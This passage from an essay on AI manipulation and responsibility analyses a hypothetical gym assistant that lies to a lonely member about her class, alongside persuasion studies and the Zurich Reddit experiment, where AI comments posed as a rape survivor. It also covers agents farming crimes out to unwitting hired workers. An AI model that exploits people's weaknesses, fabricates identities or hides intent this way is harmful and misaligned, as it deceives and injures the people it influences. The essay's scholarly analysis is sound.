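Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the gym finds a log in which the assistant reasons that Dana will feel too guilty to leave if it mentions her class. That reasoning may have caused the message, or it may only be a plausible story about it, since the log is also text that the model produced. A log that mentions only Dana's fitness would be just as inconclusive, as would Joan's claim that she simply likes giving presents.

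Models don't always act on the reasons they write down. In one run of the block-stacking experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It then built a poor tower without taking them. In one of the GPT-4 trials, the model did act on its written reasoning. The researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, did so, and then moved on to "banana".

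Logs are most useful for suggesting what to test. If a log records that the assistant used guilt to secure a renewal, engineers can have it write to a member who has already renewed for the year. If the guilt disappears, the log was probably right about the aim. If the assistant still uses guilt, something else was producing it.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read the maze off GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The resulting maps were blurry but usually put the model and its goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were correct on the model's map. What looks like a lack of aim may therefore come from a mistaken belief. An assistant that keeps using guilt after it has stopped working may still represent guilt as effective.

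The probes also showed that the model's internal activity changed as it wrote out its reasoning. A probe could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% of the time after it. But being able to read something in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. Altering the activity directly changed the model's choices only when it was done in all layers of the network at once and at particular points in the text.

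Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that it could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton expected intent to be easier to establish in algorithms, since people can inspect their internals. Engineers can inspect the gym assistant's internals, and they can also replay the same evening with altered facts as often as they like. For now, the replays are better evidence than the internals of why the assistant told Dana that her class missed her.

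## The view that user, company and system share the manipulation

Suppose two brothers want their aunt to change her will. One knows how much she fears nursing homes, and the other makes up a story about a neighbour who died miserably in one. We would say that both brothers manipulated her. If several parties can share a manipulation, we don't have to choose between calling the gym's assistant a tool and calling it a manipulator. In version B, the manager wanted to keep Dana and didn't mind how. The software company had trained a system that could spot loneliness in old chats and use it, and the assistant made up the lie and chose the late hour. If any one of these contributions had been missing, Dana would probably not have received that message.

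But people can contribute to a wrong without committing it, just as someone who lends a burglar a ladder is not a burglar. So even if the user, company and system all contributed, it doesn't follow that all of them manipulated Dana.

### Authors and accomplices

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference, but accomplices make theirs through the principal, who commits the wrong. If a man pays a hitman to kill his enemy, the payment causes the killing and therefore the death, but only the hitman is the killer. Gardner defines killing, roughly, as causing a death in some way other than by contributing to someone else's killing. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler without food kills the child, whereas one who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the toddler is at most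 an accomplice.

Gardner calls acts like killing *nonproxyable*, because nobody can do them by getting another person to do them. He counts torture, betrayal and deceit among these. If he is right about deceit, and if the assistant deceived Dana, then the manager in version B didn't also deceive her. The manager did something closer to procuring a deceit, just as he would have if the clerk at the front desk had made up the story.

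This view works only if a machine can be the principal. Gardner allows that people can kill by accident and without fault, so a principal need not be blameworthy. On a strict reading, his definition even makes the five-year-old in *R v Michael* the baby's killer, although the court convicted the mother of murder. Under that definition, she caused the death through the five-year-old.

However, Gardner bases the distinction on rational agency. Each of us has to justify or excuse our own acts, and we answer for other people's acts only to the extent that we contributed to them. The assistant could write Dana an explanation, but on most views it doesn't owe her one. So Gardner's account allows for a faultless principal, but it doesn't show that something with no duty to justify itself can be one. To count the assistant as a principal, a defender of shared manipulation needs a reason from one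 of the other views, such as evidence that the assistant lied because of the effect it predicted.

Gardner also answers an excuse the software company might offer, that a competitor would have sold the gym an equally manipulative assistant. Arms dealers make a similar excuse. Gardner replies that a dealer has to justify his own deals, and can cite the deals he displaced only if he made his own to prevent them. The software company presumably didn't reward retention in order to keep worse assistants off the market.

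### Responsibility for what someone else does

Olle Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends the bolder claim that one person can be morally responsible for what another freely and intentionally does. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar freely decides to take revenge and kills Mouzone. In a second version, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success.

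Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, because Stringer intended the death, foresaw how it would come about, and caused it in roughly that way. Omar is fully to blame too. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth, and Anglo-American lawyers would say that Omar's free and informed act breaks the causal connection between Stringer and the death. Blomberg accepts that this may be a sensible policy for courts, which can rarely be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw, but he doesn't think moral blame has to follow the same rule.

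Some philosophers object that Stringer has too little control, since Omar might see a police car outside the house and give up. Blomberg thinks a reliable chain of causes matters mainly because it makes the result easier to foresee, and that someone who foresees the result anyway is no less responsible for it. This matters for developers, whose decisions affect people like Dana only after months of model training and through a gym they may know little about.

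The comparison between Omar and the gun also helps when one of the parties cannot be blamed. Stringer is equally to blame whether he acts through a gun, which isn't responsible for anything, or through a man who acts freely. If that's right, we can decide how much the manager or the company is to blame without first deciding what kind of thing the assistant is. Proving that the assistant was a manipulator in its own right would not reduce the company's blame.

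Blomberg's argument doesn't make the assistant a partner in blame, though. His conditions for moral responsibility include being aware of an act's moral significance and being able to feel and understand emotions such as guilt and indignation. He holds that meeting all the conditions is enough for responsibility, but accepts that some may be unnecessary. Failing them therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is blameless, but it removes the usual grounds for blaming it. He also distinguishes "knowing who did it" from knowing who is morally responsible. Stringer could be fully to blame for the killing even if the word "kill" applies only to Omar. Likewise, the assistant could be the one that manipulated Dana while all the blame belongs to people.

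How much blame each person deserves depends on their own attitude. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer isn't to blame for the brutality. Blomberg adds that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong is plausibly to blame for it, but less than fully. This fits the manager in version B better than the instrument view does, because he is to blame for permitting whatever worked, but he didn't make up the classmates.

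### Reading people's fault from the system

A court that accepts all this still has to work out what each party contributed. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that it should examine how the AI system operates and use the findings as evidence about the people behind it. Three features of the system stand in for three elements of legal fault:

- Goal-directedness stands in for intent. The evidence includes the reward that the developer used in training and any goals implicit in the training data.
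- Predictive processing stands in for foresight. The evidence includes what the system could have learned from its training data, and any warnings or risk scores it recorded.
- Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care. The evidence includes filters, tests and requirements for human approval.

For the last of these, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party breaches its duty of care if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. To take invented numbers, suppose checking what the assistant says about other members would cost $10,000, and not checking creates a 10% chance of $500,000 in harm. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company should have paid for the check.

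Mukherjee and Chang analyze the system as an actor but deny that it is a legal person. They compare this with Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personhood but could do business with a fund that their master provided. The master was liable in full for a transaction he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Mukherjee and Chang call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the system to the people who shaped it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, often stops a court from reaching the people behind the company. Like Abbott and Sarch, Mukherjee and Chang worry that an AI "person" would protect its makers in the same way.

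The court then draws a graph whose nodes are people, companies and AI agents. Each arrow shows who influenced whom and is labelled with the kind of influence and a weight of heavy, moderate or light, according to its legal significance. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and the program launches other programs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the user had no idea this would happen, the user's arrow is light. The developer's arrow is heavy if the developer rewarded fast data collection, ignored warnings in the program's records and fitted only a weak filter.

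Version C has much the same shape. Suppose the software company's engineers saw invented classmates in test conversations and released the assistant anyway. A court might then weight the links like this:

| Link | Kind of influence | Evidence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software company → assistant | Training and design | It rewarded retention, knew about the invented classmates and added no check on such claims | Heavy |
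| Manager → assistant | Instruction | He asked for polite, truthful reminders and had no warning of anything else | Light |
| Gym → assistant | Choosing and using the product | It depends on whether anyone at the gym read the messages or received complaints | Light or moderate |
| Assistant → Dana | The late-night lie | It was a likely result of the training | None, since the assistant cannot be liable |

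The last link still matters. In the copyright example, Mukherjee and Chang use the equivalent link to show that the program's conduct was the risk the developer had created, not a random accident, so it doesn't break the chain of causation. They suggest that a goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" points to recklessness or negligence rather than a specific intent to harm. A reward for retaining gym members is similar to such a goal.

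In version B, "whatever works" would make the manager's link much heavier, and the company's link wouldn't become lighter to compensate.

The gym's separate link has a parallel in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, in which rental applicants alleged that a vendor's screening scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. The court also let the housing discrimination claims against a landlord go ahead, holding that landlords cannot outsource their legal obligations to a vendor. The vendor later settled and agreed to withhold its scores for many voucher applicants for five years. Mukherjee and Chang would draw one link for the vendor's design and another for the landlord's decision to use the scores.

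They would also treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its own system flagged, even if it avoided reading the system's transcripts, and they would expect more of developers whose systems predict more. If the assistant recorded that the story about the class was untrue but likely to work, the company couldn't plead ignorance just because nobody had opened the file.

The substitution for intent is the weakest of the three. As the video recommender showed, the same reward can produce systems with different aims. The reward for retention is therefore good evidence of what the company asked for but poor evidence of what the assistant was aiming at when it wrote to Dana. A court looking for human fault mainly needs evidence of what the company asked for. But we can't use the graph to determine whether the assistant was a manipulator, and Mukherjee and Chang don't claim that we can. For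 the purposes of criminal law, they call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party's responsibility for a harm from 0 to 1, with separate scores for different dimensions of responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang describe responsibility in words instead. Scores make cases easier to compare, but a score of 0.7 for the software company would be no better supported than "heavy" if both came from the same test conversations.

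### When the people are the innocent agents

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people through websites for casual work. These agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One such website, RentAHuman, lets them post jobs directly. One agent there offered to pay someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

An AI agent could also divide a criminal plan into errands that are each lawful and look harmless. The people who run the errands wouldn't know what they were part of. In law they would be innocent agents, like Saunders's wife, who gave their child an apple without knowing it was poisoned. They could lose that protection if they knew of the crime, or suspected it and chose not to ask.

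Suppose the gym's assistant pays a stranger to phone Dana and say that her class misses her, after telling him that this is true. The stranger has a mind and a conscience, and Dana hears only from him. Yet he doesn't seem to be manipulating her, because he believes he is passing on a kind message. The assistant chose which weakness to exploit, what story to tell and when to call. The stranger is its instrument, so we can't assume that the machine is always the instrument.

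A defender of the instrument view can reply that the stranger and the assistant are both instruments of the manager or the software company. This reply works if the manager or the company wanted this sort of manipulation or was reckless about it. If neither was at fault in either way, then on this view Dana's phone call involved two instruments that nobody was using.

Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios, which differ in what the user intended. In the first, the user has a lawful goal and the agent pursues it by criminal means. In his example, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with hired people running the meetings. The user didn't intend a crime and, as Krook tells it, the developer didn't foresee one. The hired people are liable only if they knew, so it is possible that nobody is liable.

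In the second scenario the user is anonymous, so nobody can tell what the user intended or whether the agent was following instructions. The hired people may be the only humans the police can find. Krook thinks this would give the police a strong incentive to hold those people responsible, however little they knew.

The third user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people to help. The user is guilty in principle, however many layers lie in between. Guilt is hard to prove because each branch may have information only about its own part, and the harm may be many steps removed from the original instruction.

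Krook's full analysis covers five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person. Of the 20 resulting combinations, he finds the party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, depending on knowledge, intent or negligence, and not liable in nine. The count of nine makes the problem look larger than it is. Five of those are the AI agent itself, which no court can convict, and a crime can still be punished when the developer is innocent if the user is guilty. The serious case is the one in which the user has a lawful goal, which is also the closest to version C.

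An AI system can also be in the position of an accomplice. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him that December in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had influenced him but noted that he had intended to kill before those conversations. Encouragement need not be decisive to count as complicity. Under the English rule, which Gardner agrees with, it only has to have actually encouraged the person who commits the crime. Krook thinks a person who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

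### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Krook credits the philosopher Andreas Matthias with introducing the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. Manufacturers are traditionally held responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee or control, so it seems unfair to hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what they do.

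The variation on version C with the careful developer has such a gap, and Mukherjee and Chang accept it. If neither reasonable inquiry by the developer nor the system's own predictions revealed the risk, they would find no fault, which they consider fair protection for careful developers. Krook thinks leaving a crime with no one responsible is unjust to victims. He would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Users and the people whom agents hire would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for systemic risks.

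Either way, the gap concerns blame and liability, and the assistant may still have manipulated Dana.

In the problem of many hands, by contrast, many people are at fault, each to a small degree. One engineer at the software company might know that the assistant invents classmates, while another knows that lonely members are the most likely to believe it. American courts can treat the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. Krook describes an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", which infers a company's state of mind from its policies and processes. Both approaches allow a court to hold the company at fault without identifying a single guilty engineer.

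Neither helps much when the people involved belong to different organisations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility for AI agents cannot be clearly attributed or enforced under current designs, and leaves open whether it should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered its behaviour or the organisation that deployed it. Mukherjee and Chang concede that an agent might pick up tactics from thousands of others on a shared platform. It may then be impossible to trace its conduct to any one person's choices, although the platform's operator would still be accountable for letting the agents interact without moderation.

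Some responsibility gaps arise from how people divide up decisions, with no machine involved. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that combine their members' separate judgements on several criteria. Such a procedure can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" (roughly, different people answering for different parts of the outcome) only if one member decides everything. Dana's gym isn't a committee, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it suggests that when several parties have shaped the message, we shouldn't expect to find one who answers for all of it.

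### Whether sharing dilutes blame

Critics of shared responsibility fear that each party will blame the others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns, citing Helen Nissenbaum, that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". The software company could say the gym chose the product, the gym could say the company trained it, and both could blame the assistant.

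This argument assumes a fixed amount of blame to go round. Blomberg calls this the "pie model" and rejects it. Omar's guilt does not reduce Stringer's, and the brother who made up the story about the neighbour is no less to blame because his brother helped. Compensation does work like a pie, since Dana needs to get the gym's fees back only once, and courts can divide the bill according to each party's fault. But a company that pays 60% of the bill may still be fully to blame for what it did.

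The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains that he would by default assign full moral responsibility to every actor causally relevant to a harmful outcome, whatever they intended. This default can be overridden, and often would have to be. In version C, it covers the manager who asked for the truth. Taken literally, it might even cover Dana, whose old chats revealed that she was lonely. The same paper objects that people who couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented a harm are poor candidates for blame, even if they helped to cause it. Several parties can each be fully responsible, but each party's responsibility has to be established separately.

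People seem to follow the pie model to some extent, whatever philosophers think of it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to judge scenarios in which an AI system contributed to a harm. When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants rated the human user's part lower, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So companies and users may well succeed in shifting blame onto each other. The experiment doesn't show whether blaming the AI reduces the blame people receive, because the researchers added a person to the story, not a machine. Participants also judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored worrying test results for profit or had never run the tests. If the public reacts the same way, a company has little to gain by skipping the tests.

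A harder problem for the shared view is deciding how much a party must contribute to count as one of the manipulators. In version A, the assistant corrected the manager's spelling and smoothed his tone, which may have made the message slightly more effective. The phone company also contributed by carrying the message. Neither manipulated Dana, so causal contribution isn't enough. The case for calling the assistant a manipulator is much stronger in versions B and C, where it decided which weakness to use and when, and in version C it did so without being asked to manipulate anyone.

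## Whether choosing the target and the weakness makes the act the system's

In version B, the assistant worked out that Dana was lonely and decided to use her loneliness. *Targeting* means choosing whom to influence, or which of their traits or weaknesses to use. An assistant that does the targeting contributes something the manager neither chose nor knew about. This may be the most natural reason to call the manipulation the assistant's own act.

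How much the assistant contributes depends on what the manager leaves it to decide. If he types, "Dana is lonely, so tell her that her class misses her," he has supplied the profile and chosen the weakness. If he types, "Find the lonely members and tell them their class misses them," the assistant has to infer from old chats who is lonely, but the manager still chose loneliness. If he types, "Keep her, whatever works," the assistant infers what Dana is like and also decides which weakness to use. If he asks it to keep as many members as it can, it may also decide to target Dana and leave other members alone.

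Nearly all the experiments on personalised persuasion test a supplied profile, so they say less about version B than their headlines suggest.

### What personalisation adds

The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated online for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents were also given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. This means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time.

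That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knows. To see what the personal information adds, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The difference looked significant in the original article, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment was probably too small to settle whether personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive, and on its own it doesn't show that it did. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same information.

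The profile in this experiment came from a survey. The researchers told GPT-4 to use it "astutely", so the model decided which of the six facts to use and how. But the researchers chose those six facts, and facts such as being 45 or having a job are hardly weaknesses.

A much larger study gives a more precise figure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

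- adding the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions
- training the model on conversations that included such information along with demographic and political details
- using a second model, which had the same personal data, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies

In these experiments too, people supplied the profile. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to a shift in opinion of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

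Other methods worked better and used no knowledge of the person. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. For open-source models, using a second model to pick the replies it predicted would be most persuasive added 2.32 points. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. So a system can mislead people quite effectively without targeting any of them.

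The researchers also chose the trait in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), an advertising experiment. They asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness (roughly, curiosity and imagination) or neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). They then showed each of 400 participants one advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. After seeing GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people. For its neuroticism advertisement, the scores were 3.77 for people high in neuroticism and 4.15 for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neuroticism is the closest thing to a weakness in any of these trials, and aiming at it didn't help. In a second study, with 800 participants and no personalisation, people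 preferred AI-generated advertisements to human ones by 59.1% to 40.9%.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured how much people donated to cancer charities. Each participant received a ten-cent bonus and read six appeals, half of them by GPT-4.5 and half by people. Some appeals suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a very different reader, and some were generic. The writers, human or AI, knew which group they were addressing, so the profile was also supplied here. In the first experiment, with 658 people, well-matched appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus in response to well-matched appeals and 11.1% in response to generic ones. Caffier and colleagues found no sign that the gain in donations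 depended on whether a person or GPT-4.5 had written the appeal.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between language models and human persuaders. The standardised difference was 0.02; researchers usually call 0.2 small. Only one of the seven studies, the GPT-4 debating experiment, used personalisation, so the average is almost no evidence about targeting. A later trial, described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), tested personalisation. Opposing arguments moved people's political attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and personalised messages did no better than a single generic one.

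### Why the results differ

Targeting can only help if different people respond to different things. Suppose half of a gym's members are lonely and half are not, and that the numbers are as follows (they are invented):

| Message | Lonely members who stay | Other members who stay | All members who stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your class misses you" | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| A discount | 10% | 40% | 25% |
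| The better of these two for each member | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A well-written list of benefits | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Targeting gains 15 points over sending everyone the discount and two points over sending everyone the list of benefits. So the gain an experiment finds from personalisation depends on how good its generic message is and how much its participants differ.

Hackenburg and colleagues read their small gain as evidence that people respond fairly similarly to political arguments. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to people's attributes. This may be because the best case for a policy doesn't depend much on who is reading it, or because GPT-4 was wrong about what narrow demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) point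 out that their experiment tested only one model with one way of prompting, and they expect that others may find gains.

The kind of profile probably matters too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they were matched to people's psychological profiles than when they were not personalised. Knowing that someone has nobody to talk to in the evenings may tell a writer a lot more about what would move her than knowing that she is young, female and left-leaning.

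Meguellati and colleagues compared people whom an advertisement suited with people whom it didn't, so part of the gap for openness may come from the advertisement putting off readers it didn't suit rather than persuading the others. The charity experiments suggest that a message meant for someone else can do worse than a generic one. It's also easier to say that one would buy a phone than to change one's mind about immigration or give away part of a bonus.

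*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper mainly about systems that adapt to people's physiological signals, still describes the evidence as mixed, with large studies finding little benefit over strong generic prompts. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in these trials with much more capable ones, which may be better at using a profile.

A bigger limitation for Dana's case is that none of these trials gave a system someone's private conversations and let it decide which weakness to exploit. Most of them measured persuasion but not whether it was manipulative. Personalised persuasion can be respectable, since a model that is given someone's reasons for doubting a policy can address them. In the debating experiment, GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and facts, and its style hardly changed when it had personal information.

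### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich delegated more of the targeting, and did so outside the laboratory. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and can award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised reply, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

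After dropping posts that users later deleted, the researchers had 478 observations. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human replies. The profiling therefore seems to have added very little, though the experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit, since the confidence intervals were 13% to 25% for personalised replies and 12% to 23% for generic ones.

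Many of the comments relied on made-up identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that wrote "as a Black man" about the Black Lives Matter movement. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists others, including a supposed trauma counsellor. On the trickery account, such comments are manipulative even if their arguments are good, because they appeal to readers' trust in experiences that nobody had.

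The work was divided like this:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
| --- | --- |
| Which forum to use, and to what end | The researchers |
| Whose posts to answer | The researchers' rule, which covered new posts unless a model judged that they needed recent knowledge |
| Which traits to look for | The researchers |
| What a particular poster was like | A profiling model |
| What to argue, and in whose voice | The drafting models, which produced 16 candidates per post |
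| Which candidate to use | A judging model, by knockout tournament |
| Whether the comment was fit to post | A researcher who read it |

The profiling model had little freedom. Its prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed the traits and nearly all the permitted answers, such as "progressive, conservative, centrist, unknown" for politics. The drafting models had more freedom, since the planned prompt discussed in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) left the strategy to the model and allowed it to make up a persona. So the models inferred the profiles and had considerable freedom in how to influence people, but they did not choose the people. The survivor's story may not have involved targeting at all, because it was a reply to a post about sexual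 violence against men, and a model could have written it without knowing anything about the poster.

The profiling prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The mother in *R v Michael* similarly told the nurse that the laudanum was medicine, so the profiling model is in much the same position as the nurse. It is harder to treat the drafting models as innocent in this way, because no false information from the researchers could explain why one of them claimed to have been 15 when an older woman targeted it.

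The researchers told the moderators that they "did not write any comments ourselves" but had checked each one for harm. Checking and approving the comments made them the researchers' own, even if the researchers wrote none of them. Someone who reads an invented story of abuse and approves it for posting has adopted it, just as the gym's manager would have adopted the lie about Dana's class if he had read it and pressed "send". The researchers also decided to personalise the arguments. According to the CMV Mod Team, they switched to personalised arguments from the values-based ones that the university's ethics commission had authorised, without consulting the commission first.

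Everyone who responded officially held the researchers responsible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. But these reactions concern blame and liability, so they don't rule out that the drafting models also manipulated people.

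If the researchers had let the models post without review, they would still have chosen the forum, the aim and the five traits, but they would not have known that a model was about to claim to be a rape survivor. That case would be much closer to version B.

### The guided missile

A heat-seeking missile picks out the heat of an aircraft's engine and follows it. The pilot who fired it, not the missile, does the killing, even if the pilot can no longer see the missile or the aircraft. If selecting and tracking a target doesn't make the killing the missile's own act, it's unclear why doing the same should make the manipulation the assistant's own act.

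The pilot chose which aircraft to shoot down, but an attack can be a person's act even when a machine chooses the target. Suppose a commander sends up a drone that circles over a battlefield until its camera finds something that looks like an enemy tank. The drone selects the tank, and the commander may never learn which one it was, but we would still say that the commander destroyed it. Likewise, if a fraudster tells a program to email everyone over 80, the people who are deceived are the fraudster's victims, even though the program selected them.

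More importantly, the missile and the drone apply a rule that people gave them. Engineers decided that the missile should follow heat, and the commander wanted tanks hit. An assistant that looks for lonely members on the manager's orders is also applying the manager's rule. The manager chose to exploit loneliness, and the assistant only works out which members are lonely. So inferring the profile, however skillfully, isn't enough to make the act the assistant's.

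In version B, the manager gave no such rule, and the more open an instruction is, the more of the choice it leaves to whoever carries it out. The clerk at the front desk was also told to do "whatever works," and we don't conclude that the clerk's choices were all the manager's. This holds even if, as a defender of the instrument view might say, "whatever works" is itself a rule that loneliness happened to satisfy.

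The missile comparison is also weaker because the missile's selection determines only who is killed, while the assistant's selection helped determine whether its act was manipulation at all. The assistant could have sent Dana an honest reminder, which wouldn't have been manipulation, but it chose to use her loneliness and invent a message from her class. The comparison therefore keeps some force if manipulation, like murder, consists in bringing about a result, but loses most of it if manipulation, like theft, consists in doing a particular thing.

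Who chose the weakness doesn't always determine who the manipulator is. Suppose the manager tells the clerk that Dana is lonely and gives the clerk the lie to read to her. A clerk who knows it's a lie and reads it anyway is also manipulating Dana, despite having chosen neither the target nor the weakness. A simple program could contain a table that pairs "mentions few friends" with "your class misses you". The program selects Dana's weakness in a thin sense, but the person who wrote the table has already made the choice.

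The choice of weakness is mainly evidence of functional intent. It is hard to pick the weakness that suits a particular person, out of everything in her chats, without predicting how she will react, so a system that does this reliably probably has such intent. The choice also weakens the manager's claim to be the author of that part of the manipulation.

For targeting to make the manipulation the system's own, then, nobody should have specified the weakness or given the system a rule that picks it out. The system should have selected the weakness because of the effect it predicted. Using the weakness should also be part of what makes the influence manipulative. If the assistant had noticed that Dana was left-handed and told her about left-handed golf lessons, its use of that trait wouldn't have made the influence manipulative.

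Engineers could test most of this by replaying the evening with the same instruction but changing Dana's old chats so that she has plenty of friends and is vain about her fitness. If the assistant now tells her that she'll lose her figure, it was fitting the weakness to the person. If it still says that the class misses her, it probably uses that line on everybody and didn't target her. To find out whether it chose loneliness for its effect, they could restore the original chats and tell it that appeals to loneliness no longer work, as in the test for its guilt messages.

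The replays wouldn't show where a tendency to look for loneliness came from. If the software company had told the assistant to look for lonely members, the company would have chosen the weakness, just as the missile engineers chose heat. It is less clear who made the choice when a model learns in training to single out susceptible users and nobody intended it to.

### Whether a small effect matters

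Whose act something was doesn't depend on how well it worked. A con man who studies a widow for weeks has still played on her grief, even if he gets no more money from her than his usual story would have brought in. So even if personalisation adds less than half a percentage point on average, targeting can still matter to whether the act is the system's. An effect that small could reasonably affect how much regulators should worry.

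An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. We would see the same 0.43-point gain if personalisation moved one person in ten by 4.3 points and had no effect on the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues think such large differences are unlikely, and for political arguments they may well be right. But their participants were paid adults discussing public policy, and a lonely person deciding whether to leave her gym may respond differently.

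The size of the effect does matter to how we can describe what the assistant did. If Dana would have stayed after any polite reminder, the assistant played on her loneliness but didn't manipulate her into staying. Someone who uses "manipulate" only for successful influence would then have to call this attempted manipulation.

It also matters for the explanatory test, which requires that the message's manipulative effect help explain why the assistant sends such messages. If appeals to a person's particular weakness rarely keep more members than a good generic message, then rewarding retention does little to teach a system to make them. A system that targets someone's loneliness is then more likely to be copying the salesmen in its training text. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the test is met, because training can reinforce even a small advantage if it appears consistently over many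 thousands of conversations.

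## Whether choosing the moment and adapting to reactions makes the act the system's

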